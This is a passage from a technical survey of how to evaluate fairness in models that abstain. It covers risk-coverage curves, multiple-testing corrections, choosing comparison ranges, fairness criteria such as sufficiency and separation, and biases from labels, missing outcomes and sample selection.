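Testing many groups produces false alarms. In 44 independent tests of groups that don't differ, about two would have a *p*-value below 0.05. Dang and colleagues ran 44 tests and applied the Benjamini-Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the reported disparities. It sorts the *m* *p*-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is no greater than its rank times 0.05/*m*, and counts that result and all those before it as significant. A gender disparity with a *p*-value of 0.025 was not significant after the correction.

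With 200 shuffles, the smallest possible *p*-value is 1/201, or about 0.005. To be significant after correction for multiple comparisons, a single disparity among 44 tests needs a *p*-value of at most about 0.0011, which requires at least 879 shuffles. The intervals in the audit by Sahoo and colleagues have no correction for multiple comparisons.

Summary measures have a related problem. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, show that the gap between the best and worst groups, the average absolute deviation and the variance between groups all tend to be too large. If a model is 80% accurate in each of 100 groups of 50 people, the measured accuracies will still have a standard deviation of about 5.7 points. Their correction subtracts the average sampling variance. For selective risk at a fixed threshold, with *K* groups and *n*_k answers in group *k*, this gives

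$$\text{corrected variance} = \text{variance of the group risks} - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{R_k(1-R_k)}{n_k}$$

The correction must be about twice as large inside a bootstrap, because resampling adds noise to the sampling error already in the data. In simulations with 100 equally accurate groups, ordinary 95% bootstrap intervals never contained the true variance of zero, while the doubly corrected intervals contained it more than 99% of the time.

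Some groups are too small for any test to detect a disparity. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) calculates this limit for rejection rates. If a model rejects 30% of people overall, it must reject at least 6 people in a group of 10 before a test can detect a disadvantage. If it rejects 90% overall, the group must have at least 35 members, even if the model rejects all of them.

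Their method uses a normal approximation when there are at least 30 cases of each result both inside and outside the group, and a Bayesian interval otherwise. In the worked example, applying this rule to errors and correct answers would allow the normal approximation only at 80% and 100% pooled coverage, because group A has only 17 errors at 60%.

*Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (Tang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for testing many groups at once, including overlapping ones such as women and women under 25. The method reweights the test cases to remove the disparities, keeping the weights as close to equal as possible. The more the weights have to change, the stronger the evidence that the disparities are real. In the paper's simulations, the method was much faster than the bootstrap and gave more accurate intervals. For a fixed threshold, an evaluator could apply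 it to selective risk by including only the cases the model answered in each group.

Tang and colleagues also propose certifying a model as fair when the test finds no significant disparity. This would make a model easier to certify when there is less data. An evaluator who wants evidence of equality should instead choose a tolerable gap in advance and require the whole interval to fall within it.

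*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) proposes a score called significant excess, which is the distance from zero to the nearer end of a gap's interval, or zero if the interval contains zero. With the intervals in the table above, the gap between A and B has a significant excess of 13.2 points at 20% coverage and 4.5 points at full coverage. The score excludes gaps that could be due to chance, but it shrinks as a group gets smaller, even if the disparity stays the same. Averaging it over many small groups could therefore make a harmful model look fair, so the evaluator should also report each group's gap and interval.

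## Comparing models over different ranges of coverage

In the worked example, the average gap between groups A and B is 25.0 percentage points from 20% to 60% pooled coverage, and 16.7 points from 60% to 100%. Reporting only the second figure would make the same model look fairer on the same data.

Raw areas mislead even more, because a narrow range gives a small area.

| Pooled coverage | Average gap | Area between curves |
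|---|---|---|
| 20% to 40% | 26.8 points | 0.054 |
| 20% to 60% | 25.0 points | 0.100 |
| 60% to 100% | 16.7 points | 0.067 |
| 20% to 100% | 20.9 points | 0.167 |

The range from 20% to 40% has the largest average gap and the smallest area. Dividing each area by the width of its range removes the effect of width, but doesn't make gaps at low and high coverage comparable.

### Why models have different ranges

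Some models learn during training when to abstain, with one target coverage. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a 2019 method by Geifman and El-Yaniv as choosing which cases to answer to minimize selective risk under a constraint on coverage. An evaluator can move such a model's threshold to get other coverages, but the model was not trained for them. If the evaluator instead trains a new model for each coverage, each point on the resulting curve comes from a different model.

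Tied scores also limit the range, because no threshold can separate them. In *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026), the models output their confidence as a whole number from 0 to 100, which allows at most 101 different scores. Sahoo and colleagues tested a score that counts how many of four altered copies of an image receive the same prediction as the original. This score has five possible values, so its curve has at most five points.

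Even without exact ties, scores can bunch together. In *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026), raising the threshold from 0.71 to 0.83 lowered coverage only from 63.7% to 63.0%. Raising it further to 0.92 lowered coverage to 17.3%.

A language model that declines in words, for example by answering "I don't know", has no threshold to adjust, so it gives only one point on the risk-coverage curve. In *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to move that point by retraining with TruthRL, which rewards correct answers, penalises errors and gives a fixed reward for abstaining. Across three abstention rewards, coverage varied by less than 5 percentage points in eight of nine combinations of model and dataset. Adding a confidence threshold afterwards can only lower coverage, so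 it gives only the part of the curve at or below the model's original coverage.

A model may also miss its planned coverage because the operator set the threshold on other data. With a target of 90% on Waterbirds, the models that Sahoo and colleagues tested answered between 87.0% and 92.4% of the test images. In the worked example, the gap between the groups grows by almost 0.4 points for each point of coverage lost between 100% and 80%. At that rate, a model with 87% coverage would show a gap about 1.1 points larger than it would at the 90% target.

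The gap can be much larger when the data differ more. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* set thresholds to keep the error rate within 10%. Llama-3.1-8B answered 70% of a set of science questions when the threshold came from similar questions, but only 29% when it came from a harder benchmark. Two other models answered none of the questions with the threshold from the harder benchmark.

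One group's curve may cover a shorter range than another's. If the evaluator requires at least 25 answers per group, group B's curve starts at 40% pooled coverage and group A's at 20%. The average gap is 18.9 points from 40% upwards, compared with 20.9 from 20% upwards. A minimum count can therefore make a model look fairer because the model answers fewer people in B.

### Choosing a common range

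The basic remedy is to compare the models' average gaps over one range chosen in advance, using only coverages at which every model gives enough answers in every group. The choice of range can still decide which model looks fairer. Suppose a second model has a gap of 18 points at every coverage. It looks fairer than the original model from 20% to 100% coverage, where the original's average gap is 20.9 points, but less fair from 60% to 100%, where the original's average is 16.7.

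Adding a third model with no measurable points below 60% coverage shrinks the common range and reverses the ranking of the first two models, although neither has changed. An evaluator can avoid this by basing the range on the intended use. For example, an operator whose reviewers can take at most 40% of cases doesn't need results below 60% coverage. If a model cannot cover the chosen range, its result should be reported as missing rather than calculated over a narrower range.

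Extending the curve is not a reliable way to fill in the missing part, because it can give impossible values. Group A's risk is 5.5% at 80% pooled coverage and 3.3% at 60%, so a straight line through those points would give a risk of about −1% at 20%.

The average gap also depends on the rule for filling in values between measured points. Schlett, Rathgeb and colleagues (2023), in *Considerations on the Evaluation of Biometric Quality Assessment Algorithms*, recommend a stepped curve, which changes only where the system can discard another case. With that rule, the average gap in the worked example between 60% and 100% coverage is 13.8 points instead of 16.7. The difference is large because the example has only five points, but scores with many ties cause the same problem.

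### How other fields choose the range

Researchers in biometrics face this choice when they test software that rates the quality of face images or fingerprints. They discard the lowest-quality images first and measure how often the recognition system fails to match two images of the same person. The resulting error-versus-discard curve is a risk-coverage curve with the horizontal axis reversed. *A Quantitative Method for Shoulder Presentation Evaluation in Biometric Identity Documents* (2025) calls it the standard tool for this purpose.

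The survey *Face Image Quality Assessment* (2020) describes a proposal to report both the area under the whole curve and a partial area over the first 20% of discards (coverage from 80% to 100%). Schlett and colleagues consider this limit generous because a system that discarded a fifth of its images would not count as successful in practice.

They also tested how much the upper limit on discards matters by ranking five face quality algorithms under 200 settings, which combined ten error rates before any discarding (1% to 10%) with 20 upper limits (1% to 20%). On one dataset of small, low-resolution faces, PCNet came first under one setting and last under another.

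The rankings varied most when the limit was low, and the same happened with simulated data, where the researchers knew the correct order of the algorithms. They therefore recommend the widest range that is realistic in use. This doesn't justify including very low coverage, where the curve is unstable.

Work on language models often uses the prediction-rejection ratio. *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction* (2020) defines it with three curves, one for the actual confidence score, one for a random ranking and one for a perfect ranking:

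$$\text{prediction-rejection ratio} = \frac{\text{area between actual and random curves}}{\text{area between perfect and random curves}}$$

A perfect ranking scores 1, a random one scores 0, and one worse than random scores below 0. When the curves show error rates over all coverages, the ratio equals one minus normalised AURC.

Papers use the same name for ratios calculated over different ranges of rejection rates. *Efficient Hallucination Detection for LLMs Using Uncertainty-Aware Attention Heads* (2025) calculates the ratio only up to 50% rejection because rejecting more is usually impractical. *ReDAct* (2026) uses the same limit so that heavy rejection does not inflate the results. *How Reliable are AMR Parser Outputs?* (2026), which studies programs that turn sentences into graphs of their meaning, defines the ratio over all rejection rates.

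The cap makes a clear difference in the worked example, with each group measured on its own coverage:

| Range | Group A | Group B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All coverages | 0.71 | −0.25 | 0.95 |
| 50% to 100% coverage | 0.54 | −0.13 | 0.67 |

The cap reduces the difference between the groups by almost a third. A reader who compares a capped ratio from one paper with an uncapped ratio from another could mistake that reduction for an improvement.

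When curves cross, no single range gives a fair summary, so the evaluator should show the full plot. Sahoo and colleagues found such a case with OpenAI CLIP on NICO++. The table shows the coverage gap, in points, for the two confidence scores they compared.

| Target coverage | Top-two difference | Maximum logit |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 9.0 | 7.4 |
| 80% | 6.1 | 6.4 |
| 90% | 2.8 | 4.6 |

Maximum logit has the smaller gap at 70% coverage and the larger gap at 90%. Averaging over all three rows would hide this reversal.

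### Comparing error at the same coverage

A model with a single point on the risk-coverage plot has no area under a curve, but an evaluator can still compare it with other models by measuring them at its coverage. Zhang and colleagues show why this is necessary with two hypothetical models. One answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of them right. The other answers 80% and gets 90% of them right. Of all questions, the first gets far fewer wrong (0.05% compared with 8%) but also far fewer right (4.95% compared with 72%). These figures don't show which model abstains better, because the second might also be 99% right on the 5% of questions it is most confident about.

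They adjust the threshold of the flexible model until it answers the same share of questions as the fixed one, and then compare error rates. They applied this to TruthRL on three language models and three sets of factual questions. The version of TruthRL with no reward for abstaining had an average error rate of 26.9%. The same starting models, with an adjustable threshold and semantic entropy as the confidence score, averaged 31.3%. Semantic entropy measures how much the meanings of repeated answers differ.

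These averages combine results at very different levels of coverage. TruthRL answered about 20% of the questions in one combination of model and dataset and 90% in another, and a comparison at 20% doesn't show which method would be better at 90%. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026), which tests models on scientific questions, reports error at fixed coverage levels as well as AURC.

If the cost of an error is known, single points at different coverages become comparable. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) awards 1 − *t* for a correct answer, −*t* for an error and zero for an abstention, where *t* is between 0 and 1. The average score per question is then

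$$\text{utility} = \text{coverage} \times (1 - \text{selective risk} - t)$$

For the two hypothetical models above, the one that answers 80% of questions has the higher utility unless *t* exceeds 0.894. The cautious model is therefore better only if an error does more than about 8.4 times as much harm as a correct answer does good. This comparison does not require a curve, but it depends on a judgement about how harmful errors are, which may differ between groups of people.

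### Equal pooled coverage with unequal group coverage

Two models that answer the same share of all cases can still answer different shares of each group. Suppose a language model that declines in words makes predictions for the same 1,000 people. It answers for 480 of the 800 people in group A and 120 of the 200 in group B, with 27 errors in B. Its pooled coverage is 60%, so the evaluator compares it with the original model at 60% coverage.

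| Model and coverage | People answered in B | Errors in B | B's risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, 60% of everyone | 80 | 20 | 25.0% |
| Language model, 60% of everyone | 120 | 27 | 22.5% |
| Original model, 60% of B | 120 | 28 | 23.3% |

B's error rate is 2.5 points lower with the language model. However, the original model's error rate in B would fall by 1.7 points if it answered 120 people there instead of 80. Only the remaining 0.8 points come from the language model making fewer errors at the same coverage of B.

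Both comparisons are useful. The first two rows show what would happen to B if an operator replaced one model with the other and kept the reviewers' total workload the same. The last two rows show which model is more accurate when both answer the same number of people in B.

### Comparing coverage at the same error rate

The evaluator can instead fix the error rate and compare how many cases each model answers. Yao, Zhou and colleagues did this for 51 languages in *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage* (2026), using commercial AI services from OpenAI, Microsoft and Perplexity. Each service classified 1,000 short requests by what the user wanted, such as setting an alarm, and gave a probability for each possible intent.

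For each language, the researchers used a random half of the requests to find the threshold that kept errors within 5%, and measured coverage on the other half. They repeated this 200 times. English coverage was 17.3 to 18.9 percentage points higher than the average for the other languages, depending on the service. The gap therefore remained even with a lower threshold for languages in which a service is less confident.

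This comparison is limited because the error target is hard to hit exactly and some curves never reach it. Error on the second half of the requests averaged 5.1% to 5.2% and exceeded 5% in about half of the individual tests, as we would expect from thresholds set right at the limit. With OpenAI's service, no threshold kept errors in Arabic within 5% on the full set of requests, so its coverage in Arabic counted as zero.

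A small change in the error limit can also greatly change the coverage difference between groups. In the worked example, a limit of 20% allows the model to answer everyone in both groups. With a limit of 19%, it can still answer everyone in A but nobody in B, whose error rate is never below 20%, so the coverage difference jumps from zero to 100 percentage points. Reporting coverage at several error limits makes such jumps visible.

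*Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* tests whether an error limit still holds when the mix of groups changes. The researchers set a single threshold to keep the error rate within 10%, using equal numbers of easy, medium and hard science questions. They then tested it on a set in which half the questions were hard. The error rate exceeded 10% in 47% of trials for Qwen3-4B, 32% for Llama-3.1-8B and 15% for Gemma-3-4B. With a separate threshold for each level of difficulty, the error rate never exceeded 10% for Qwen or Llama, but it did in 11% of trials for Gemma.

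The researchers defined the levels of difficulty by each model's own confidence, which could have exaggerated the effect. When they used another model's confidence instead, the single threshold still failed in 31% to 39% of trials.

With group thresholds instead of a single threshold, Qwen answered 48% of the original mix of questions, down from 85%, and Gemma answered 8%, down from 29%. Qwen's error rate also fell, from 7.0% to 1.8%, but this doesn't show that group thresholds are better for choosing which questions to answer, because Qwen answered far fewer of them. Testing that would require tightening the single threshold until Qwen also answered 48% of the questions, then comparing the error rates.

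### Models with different accuracy

Even on the same range, curves are hard to compare when the models have different error rates at full coverage. Ding and colleagues prove a theorem about when the curve reflects ranking alone. Let *T* be the share of a model's correct predictions that pass a given confidence threshold, and *F* the share of its errors that pass. Plotting *T* against *F* for every threshold gives an ROC curve for the confidence score. One curve dominates another if it is at least as good everywhere.

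The theorem states that if two models have the same accuracy, one dominates the other on the ROC plot if and only if it dominates on the risk-coverage plot. The reason is visible in the formulas for coverage *c* and selective risk, with *e* as the full-coverage error:

$$c = (1-e)\,T + e\,F, \qquad \text{selective risk} = \frac{e\,F}{c}$$

If *e* is the same for both models, then at any fixed coverage the model that answers fewer of the examples it gets wrong must answer more of the ones it gets right, so it is better on both plots. If *e* differs, the same *T* and *F* give different coverages and risks, and the argument fails.

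In the worked example, the threshold for 80% pooled coverage keeps 87.9% of A's correct predictions and 46.3% of its errors, which gives A a coverage of 83.8% and a risk of 5.5%. If the model kept the same shares in B, where it makes twice as many errors, B would have a coverage of 79.6% and a risk of 11.6%. B's curve would be worse even though confidence separated errors from correct predictions equally well in both groups.

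Ranking quality can't show which model is better in such comparisons, because it can rise when a model gets worse. In the test by Ding and colleagues described earlier, changing 20 of the 10,000 predictions from right to wrong raised ranking quality.

To adjust for unequal accuracy, Yao and colleagues recomputed coverage as if 75% of predictions were correct in every language. They left unchanged the share of correct predictions and the share of errors that passed each language's threshold. With a threshold of 0.9, English coverage was still 6.9 to 9.0 percentage points above the average of the other languages.

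The same calculation works for selective risk. The table applies it to the worked example at the threshold for 80% pooled coverage.

| | A's coverage | B's coverage | A's risk | B's risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured accuracy (A 90%, B 80%) | 83.8% | 65.0% | 5.5% | 23.1% |
| Accuracy set to 85% in both | 81.7% | 64.4% | 8.5% | 17.5% |

The risk gap falls from 17.6 to 9.0 points, while the coverage difference hardly changes. With equal accuracy, the risk gap would be zero at full coverage, so the remaining 9.0 points come from how the confidence score ranks predictions in each group. The calculation assumes that a model with different accuracy would accept the same share of its correct predictions and the same share of its errors, which may not be true of a real model.

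Zhang and colleagues separate accuracy from abstention in another way. They compare methods that start from the same model, and split the error rate at coverage *c* into three parts:

$$\text{selective risk} = \frac{e}{c} - g - \frac{1-c}{c}\,d$$

In this formula, *e* is the starting model's error rate, and *g* is the net number of errors that training corrected (errors corrected minus correct answers made wrong), divided by the number of questions answered. In the last term, *d* is the share of abstentions on questions that the starting model got wrong. In the worked example at 80% coverage, *g* is zero because only the threshold changes, and *d* is 53 out of 200. The formula gives 0.15 − 0 − 0.25 × 0.265, or 8.4%, as before.

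*d* averaged 84.3% for TruthRL and 84.6% for a threshold on semantic entropy. TruthRL's lower error rate therefore came from answering better, not from choosing better when to abstain. Models trained only for accuracy and then given a threshold did slightly better still. When the confidence score came from a small classifier that predicts correctness from the model's internal states, their average error was about 1.5 points below TruthRL's at the same coverage, but they had the lower error in only 17 of 27 comparisons.

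The split works only when the methods start from the same model and have the same coverage. Two unrelated models, or two groups with different coverages, have different values of *e*/*c*, so the evaluator cannot attribute the rest of the difference to *g* and *d* alone.

Normalised measures don't fully remove the effect of accuracy either. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Measures for Ordinal Classification through Binary Reduction* (2025) describes the prediction-rejection ratio as independent of classification performance, which is true for perfect and random rankings but not for rankings in between. Suppose a score marks 80% of correct predictions and 20% of errors as "high confidence" and the rest as "low". Its ranking quality is 0.80 whatever the error rate, but its prediction-rejection ratio over all coverages is 0.66 if the model is wrong 10% of the time and 0.62 if it is wrong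 40% of the time.

Rabanser and Papernot compare a model's ranking of its predictions with a perfect ranking at each coverage separately, so their method suits a partial range. But the result still depends on the range, because every ranking gives the same error rate at full coverage. In group B, selective risk exceeds that of a perfect ranking by 23.1 points when the model answers 65% of the group, by 9.5 points at 90%, and by 0 at 100%. Almost any confidence score would therefore look nearly perfect over a range close to full coverage.

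## What a gap does and does not show about fairness

In the worked example, group B has a higher error rate than group A at every threshold, and the model also answers less often for group B. Whether this is unfair depends on the standard of fairness. Researchers who study fair classification mostly use three standards, independence, separation and sufficiency. They usually apply these to a score that predicts an outcome, such as a borrower's estimated risk of default. For a model that abstains, the score is its confidence and the outcome is whether its prediction is correct.

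### Three criteria for a confidence score

| Criterion | What must be the same in every group | What this means for abstention |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | The distribution of confidence scores | Equal coverage at every threshold |
| Separation | The distribution of scores among correct predictions, and the distribution among errors | The model answers the same share of each group's correct predictions and the same share of its errors |
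| Sufficiency | The error rate at each score | A confidence score means the same thing in every group |

Sahoo and colleagues use independence when they look for a coverage gap of zero, and Bu and colleagues train models to satisfy sufficiency. Jones and colleagues prove in an appendix that the group-agnostic reference corresponds to separation.

The worked example fails all three. The earlier tables show unequal coverage and unequal error rates within each band. At 80% pooled coverage, the model also answers 88% of the cases it would get right in group A but 63% in group B, and 46% of the cases it would get wrong in group A but 75% in group B.

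If the groups have different full-coverage errors, no two of the criteria can normally hold together:

- **Independence and sufficiency.** As with independence and calibration, groups with the same distribution of scores and the same error rate at each score must have the same full-coverage error.
- **Independence and separation.** Let *T* be the share of correct predictions that the model answers and *F* the share of errors. If both are the same in each group, the groups' coverages differ by (*e*_B − *e*_A)(*T* − *F*), where *e* is the full-coverage error. This is zero at every threshold only if confidence says nothing about correctness.
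- **Separation and sufficiency.** At a given score, the odds of an error are *e*/(1 − *e*) times the share of errors with that score, divided by the share of correct predictions with that score. Separation makes these shares equal across groups, so the odds differ whenever *e* does. The only exceptions are scores that belong to errors alone or to correct predictions alone.

Two groups can have the same coverage and selective risk at a single threshold even if their error rates at full coverage differ. Suppose the full-coverage error rates are 10% and 20%, and the model answers 80% of each group with a selective risk of 5%. The second group's extra errors are then all among the cases where the model abstains. It would have been wrong on 30% of those cases in the first group and 80% in the second.

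### A gap without different treatment

Suppose a new model gives each of the 1,000 people a confidence of either 0.9 or 0.6. In both groups, 90% of the predictions at 0.9 are correct and 60% of those at 0.6 are correct. The groups differ only in how many people have each score.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People with a confidence of 0.9 | 640 (80%) | 100 (50%) |
| People with a confidence of 0.6 | 160 (20%) | 100 (50%) |
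| Full-coverage error | 16% | 25% |
| Coverage with a threshold of 0.7 | 80% | 50% |
| Selective risk with a threshold of 0.7 | 10% | 10% |
| AURC | 0.106 | 0.146 |
| Ranking quality | 0.68 | 0.70 |

The model meets sufficiency perfectly, yet B has a higher full-coverage error, a larger AURC and much lower coverage. These gaps arise because B has more people whose cases are hard for the model to predict. The confidence scores don't cause them, since they separate errors from correct predictions slightly better for B than they do for A.

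Selective risk is the same in both groups here because everyone above the threshold has the same score. If scores above the threshold vary, selective risk can differ too. Suppose the threshold is 0.8 and the scores above it are 0.95 and 0.85, again exactly right in both groups. If 60% of A has the higher score and 20% the lower, A's selective risk is 7.5%. If the shares in B are 10% and 40%, B's is 13%. Benger and Ligett (2026), in *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores*, describe this as a peculiarity of sufficiency. A score that meets independence or separation still does so after a threshold is applied, but even true probabilities can fail sufficiency once a single threshold turns them into yes-or-no decisions.

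Economists and statisticians call the underlying problem infra-marginality. A threshold rule treats people equally if it applies the same standard to those at the margin, near the threshold, but error rates also depend on people further from it, so they vary with the mix of cases. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) illustrates this with defendants in Broward County, Florida, where 21% of black defendants and 12% of white defendants had a later arrest for a violent offence. With such different rates, a single risk threshold produces different false positive rates even if every risk estimate is accurate. The paper concludes that differences in error rates reflect how risk is distributed in each group more than the quality of the decisions.

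Forcing the curves closer together can raise the selective risk for the group with more hard cases. To answer for 80% of B, the new model would have to include 60 of the people for whom its confidence is 0.6, which would raise B's selective risk from 10% to 21%.

### Testing whether the mix of cases explains a gap

An evaluator can check how much of a gap comes from the mix of cases. In *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) reweight the whole population so that its scores have the same distribution as one group's, then compare the reweighted error rate with the group's own. For the new model, a population with half its people at each score would have an error rate of 25%, the same as B's, so the mix explains the whole gap.

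In the original worked example, the error rate is 20% for B and 12% for the population. Weighting the pooled error rate in each confidence band by the share of B's people in that band gives 15.7%. B having more people in the low-confidence bands therefore explains 3.7 of the 8 points between them, which is less than half. The other 4.3 points come from different error rates at the same confidence. They are a net figure, because B does worse than the population in the top four bands and better in the lowest one.

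Pfohl and colleagues also applied their method to US census data, using models that do not abstain. When they predicted whether people earned more than $50,000, differences in recorded characteristics such as education explained much of the variation in performance between racial and ethnic groups. When they predicted enrolment in public health insurance, such differences generally did not explain the gaps, and adding race or ethnicity as an input improved the model's predictions for nearly all groups.

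Passing this test doesn't prove that a model is fair, because a poor model can have scores that mean the same in every group. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* gives the example of a bank that estimates default risk from an applicant's postcode alone. If black and white applicants in the same postcode default equally often, the scores are calibrated for both. But the bank can still refuse creditworthy black applicants who live in areas with high default rates, by ignoring information that would distinguish them from their neighbours.

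The same can happen with abstention. Suppose a model's confidence is 0.9 for 80% of each group and 0.6 for the rest, and these scores exactly match its accuracy. A developer then replaces every score in B with the group's average accuracy, 0.84. The scores still match the model's accuracy and no prediction has changed, but a threshold of 0.85 now excludes all of B while the model still answers for 80% of A. An evaluator who suspects this has to ask what information the developer could have used, because the curves do not show this.

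### Who bears the errors and abstentions

A gap disadvantages the people in group B whatever its cause. If the new model answers everyone, a quarter of them receive a wrong prediction, compared with 16% of group A. If it abstains on scores below 0.7, half of them depend on a reviewer, compared with a fifth of group A. Both disadvantages remain even if the scores are calibrated.

Rava, Sun and colleagues argue in *A Burden Shared is a Burden Halved* (2021) that groups should share the burden of wrong decisions equally. They used data from Broward County on COMPAS, software that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. They set a single threshold for all groups so that about 25% of the people flagged as future reoffenders would not reoffend. The overall rate was close to this target, but the rates for individual racial groups were well above or below it. Their method keeps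 the rate at or below the target in every group and abstains when it can't decide confidently.

Rava and colleagues treat an abstention as a wasted opportunity rather than an error, because a reviewer can gather more information. This is reasonable when a mortgage applicant only has to send another document. It is less convincing when people decide worse after an abstention than they would have without any model, as clinicians did in the treatment study.

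Abstention can even equalise every error measure among the answered cases. Canetti, Cohen and colleagues (2018), in *From Soft Classifiers to Hard Decisions*, start with calibrated scores and abstain at random on selected people until the remaining scores have the same distribution in each group. Any single threshold then gives both groups the same precision, false positive rate and false negative rate.

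The method could use the new model's confidence scores to abstain on 30% of each group, taking A's abstentions from the people at 0.9 and B's from those at 0.6. The model would then answer 70% of each group, with a selective risk of 18.6% in both, and each score would mean the same thing in both groups. But A's error rate would be higher than if the model had answered everyone, because the model would abstain on the people in A it was most confident about. Canetti and colleagues also warn that equality among the answered cases guarantees nothing about the whole process, which includes whoever decides the remaining cases.

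The cause of a gap still matters for choosing a remedy. Sargeant and colleagues point to evidence that uncertainty is often concentrated in under-represented groups, and more data could help there. People often argue that requiring equal error rates gives developers a reason to collect such data. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* disputes that error rates are a good guide to where information is missing. In the Broward County data, risk scores ranked defendants slightly more accurately among black defendants than among white defendants (AUC 0.76 versus 0.75), even though the false positive rate was much higher for black defendants. A developer could have equalised the false positive rates by discarding information about black defendants until their scores were barely better than random (AUC 0.57).

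A gap between two groups' risk-coverage curves is direct evidence that the model makes more errors or abstains more often on one group, but only a reason to investigate whether it treats that group differently.

### Equal areas with different results

Two groups can also have equal areas when a model serves them very differently. Their curves may cross, as in the earlier example, where each group did worse over part of the range. Their coverage at a shared threshold may also differ. Lowering every score in one group by the same amount can reduce that group's coverage at the threshold, but it doesn't change the group's area when coverage is measured within the group.

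Even identical curves and identical coverage can conceal opposite kinds of error. Suppose a model screens 200 people in each group for a disease that 40 of them have, with these results at full coverage:

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Errors | 20 of 200 | 20 of 200 |
| False alarms | 18 of 160 healthy people | 2 of 160 healthy people |
| Missed cases | 2 of 40 sick people | 18 of 40 sick people |

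If errors and correct predictions each have the same confidence scores in both groups, the two risk-coverage curves are identical. The model also meets independence, separation and sufficiency, because all three depend only on whether a prediction is correct. But it can still miss 5% of the sick people in one group and 45% in the other.

Errors differed in this way in COMPAS, which had a higher false positive rate for black defendants and a higher false negative rate for white defendants. An evaluator can detect such a pattern by drawing separate curves for people with and without the outcome, or for positive and negative predictions.

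### What the data can hide

**Biased labels.** The curves measure agreement with the recorded outcome, which may be wrong more often for one group. Courts want to know who commits a crime, but their records show who was arrested. Suppose 40 of the 200 people in a heavily policed group reoffend, and the records wrongly count another 20 as reoffending. A model that identified exactly those 40 would have a measured error rate of 10%, while one that reproduced the records would have a measured error rate of zero despite being wrong about 20 people.

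More test data of the same kind would not reveal the mistake, so the evaluator needs outside evidence about the labels. For violent crime in the US, *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* cites research in which the racial distribution of arrests matched the distribution that victims reported. Arrests for drug offences are much less reliable, because black and Hispanic people who commit these offences are more likely to be arrested than white people who commit them. The problem is smaller in lending, because a missed payment is itself the outcome the lender wants to predict.

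**Missing outcomes.** Sometimes an evaluator learns the outcomes only for the cases the model answered. At a threshold of 0.7, the new model's measured error rate is 10% in both groups, so no gap appears. But the model abstains on 160 people in A and 100 in B, and their outcomes are unknown. The full-coverage error could therefore be anywhere from 8% to 28% for A and from 5% to 55% for B.

Even when a model answers, the outcome may remain unknown. If a lender refuses everyone whom the model expects to default, nobody finds out which of them would have repaid. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*, prove that a disparity can be absent among accepted people and still exist in the whole population. One measure compares groups by the share of creditworthy applicants who get a loan. Among people who got one, that share is always 100%, so the measured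 disparity is always zero, whatever the true disparity.

Filling in missing outcomes with another model's predictions introduces a bias that depends on the share of outcomes missing in each group. Suppose the predictions understate the new model's error rate on cases with missing outcomes by 10 points in both groups. The estimated full-coverage error is then 2 points too low for A, where a fifth of outcomes are missing, and 5 points too low for B, where half are. The gap appears to be 6 points instead of 9, even though the error rate on the missing cases is understated equally in both groups. Following up a random sample of these cases in each group to find their actual outcomes avoids this bias.

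A gap between groups can show something different when an evaluator forms the groups partly by the correct answer, as Jones and colleagues do. A group's accuracy is then its recall, the share of cases with that answer that the model identifies.

Suppose 100 patients without a device have X-rays that look alike, and 10 of them have fluid around the lung. The best possible prediction for each patient is "no fluid", with a confidence of 0.9. If an evaluator groups the patients by diagnosis, the model is right about all 90 patients in one group and wrong about all 10 in the other, at the same confidence. This difference results from grouping patients by what the model is supposed to predict, whereas the same difference between men and women would be evidence of unequal treatment. The 10 missed patients still matter, but a fairer comparison would be between patients with the same diagnosis who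 differ in some other way.

**Selection into the sample.** The people in a test set may not represent those the model will serve. Suppose a clinic sees people from group B only when their symptoms are obvious, so that the new model has a confidence of 0.9 for 80% of the B patients in the test set instead of 50%. The model's full-coverage error on B would then be 16%, the same as on A. The gap would disappear in the test set but return when the model was used on everyone in B.

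In that example, each score keeps its meaning because selection depends only on how clear the symptoms are. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues show that scores can lose their meaning when selection depends on the outcome together with either the group or the person's other characteristics. A score that means the same thing for both groups in the sample can then mean different things for them in the population, and reweighting by score won't detect the difference. Real samples can be narrow as well as biased. For example, a risk assessment developed on 452 defendants in Ohio was later used across the US.

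### The deployed threshold and the average

An area averages over every threshold in its range, but people are affected only by the one the operator is using. With the new model, the area suggests an average gap in selective risk of 4.0 points when each group is measured on its own coverage. At a threshold of 0.7, the gap in selective risk is zero, and the main difference is in coverage (80% compared with 50%), which the area does not measure.

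Real models also behave differently at different target coverages. When Sahoo and colleagues changed SigLIP's confidence score from the top-two difference to the maximum logit on Waterbirds with species names, the worst group's risk rose by 2.7 points at 90% target coverage. At 80%, the change was within sampling error.

In their study of statins, Pfohl and colleagues judge models by the benefit to patients at the thresholds that clinical guidelines recommend. If risk estimates are calibrated in every group and each kind of error has the same consequences for everyone, the same threshold is best for all groups, even when their error rates differ. They stress that this does not hold if the recorded outcomes are less accurate for some groups.

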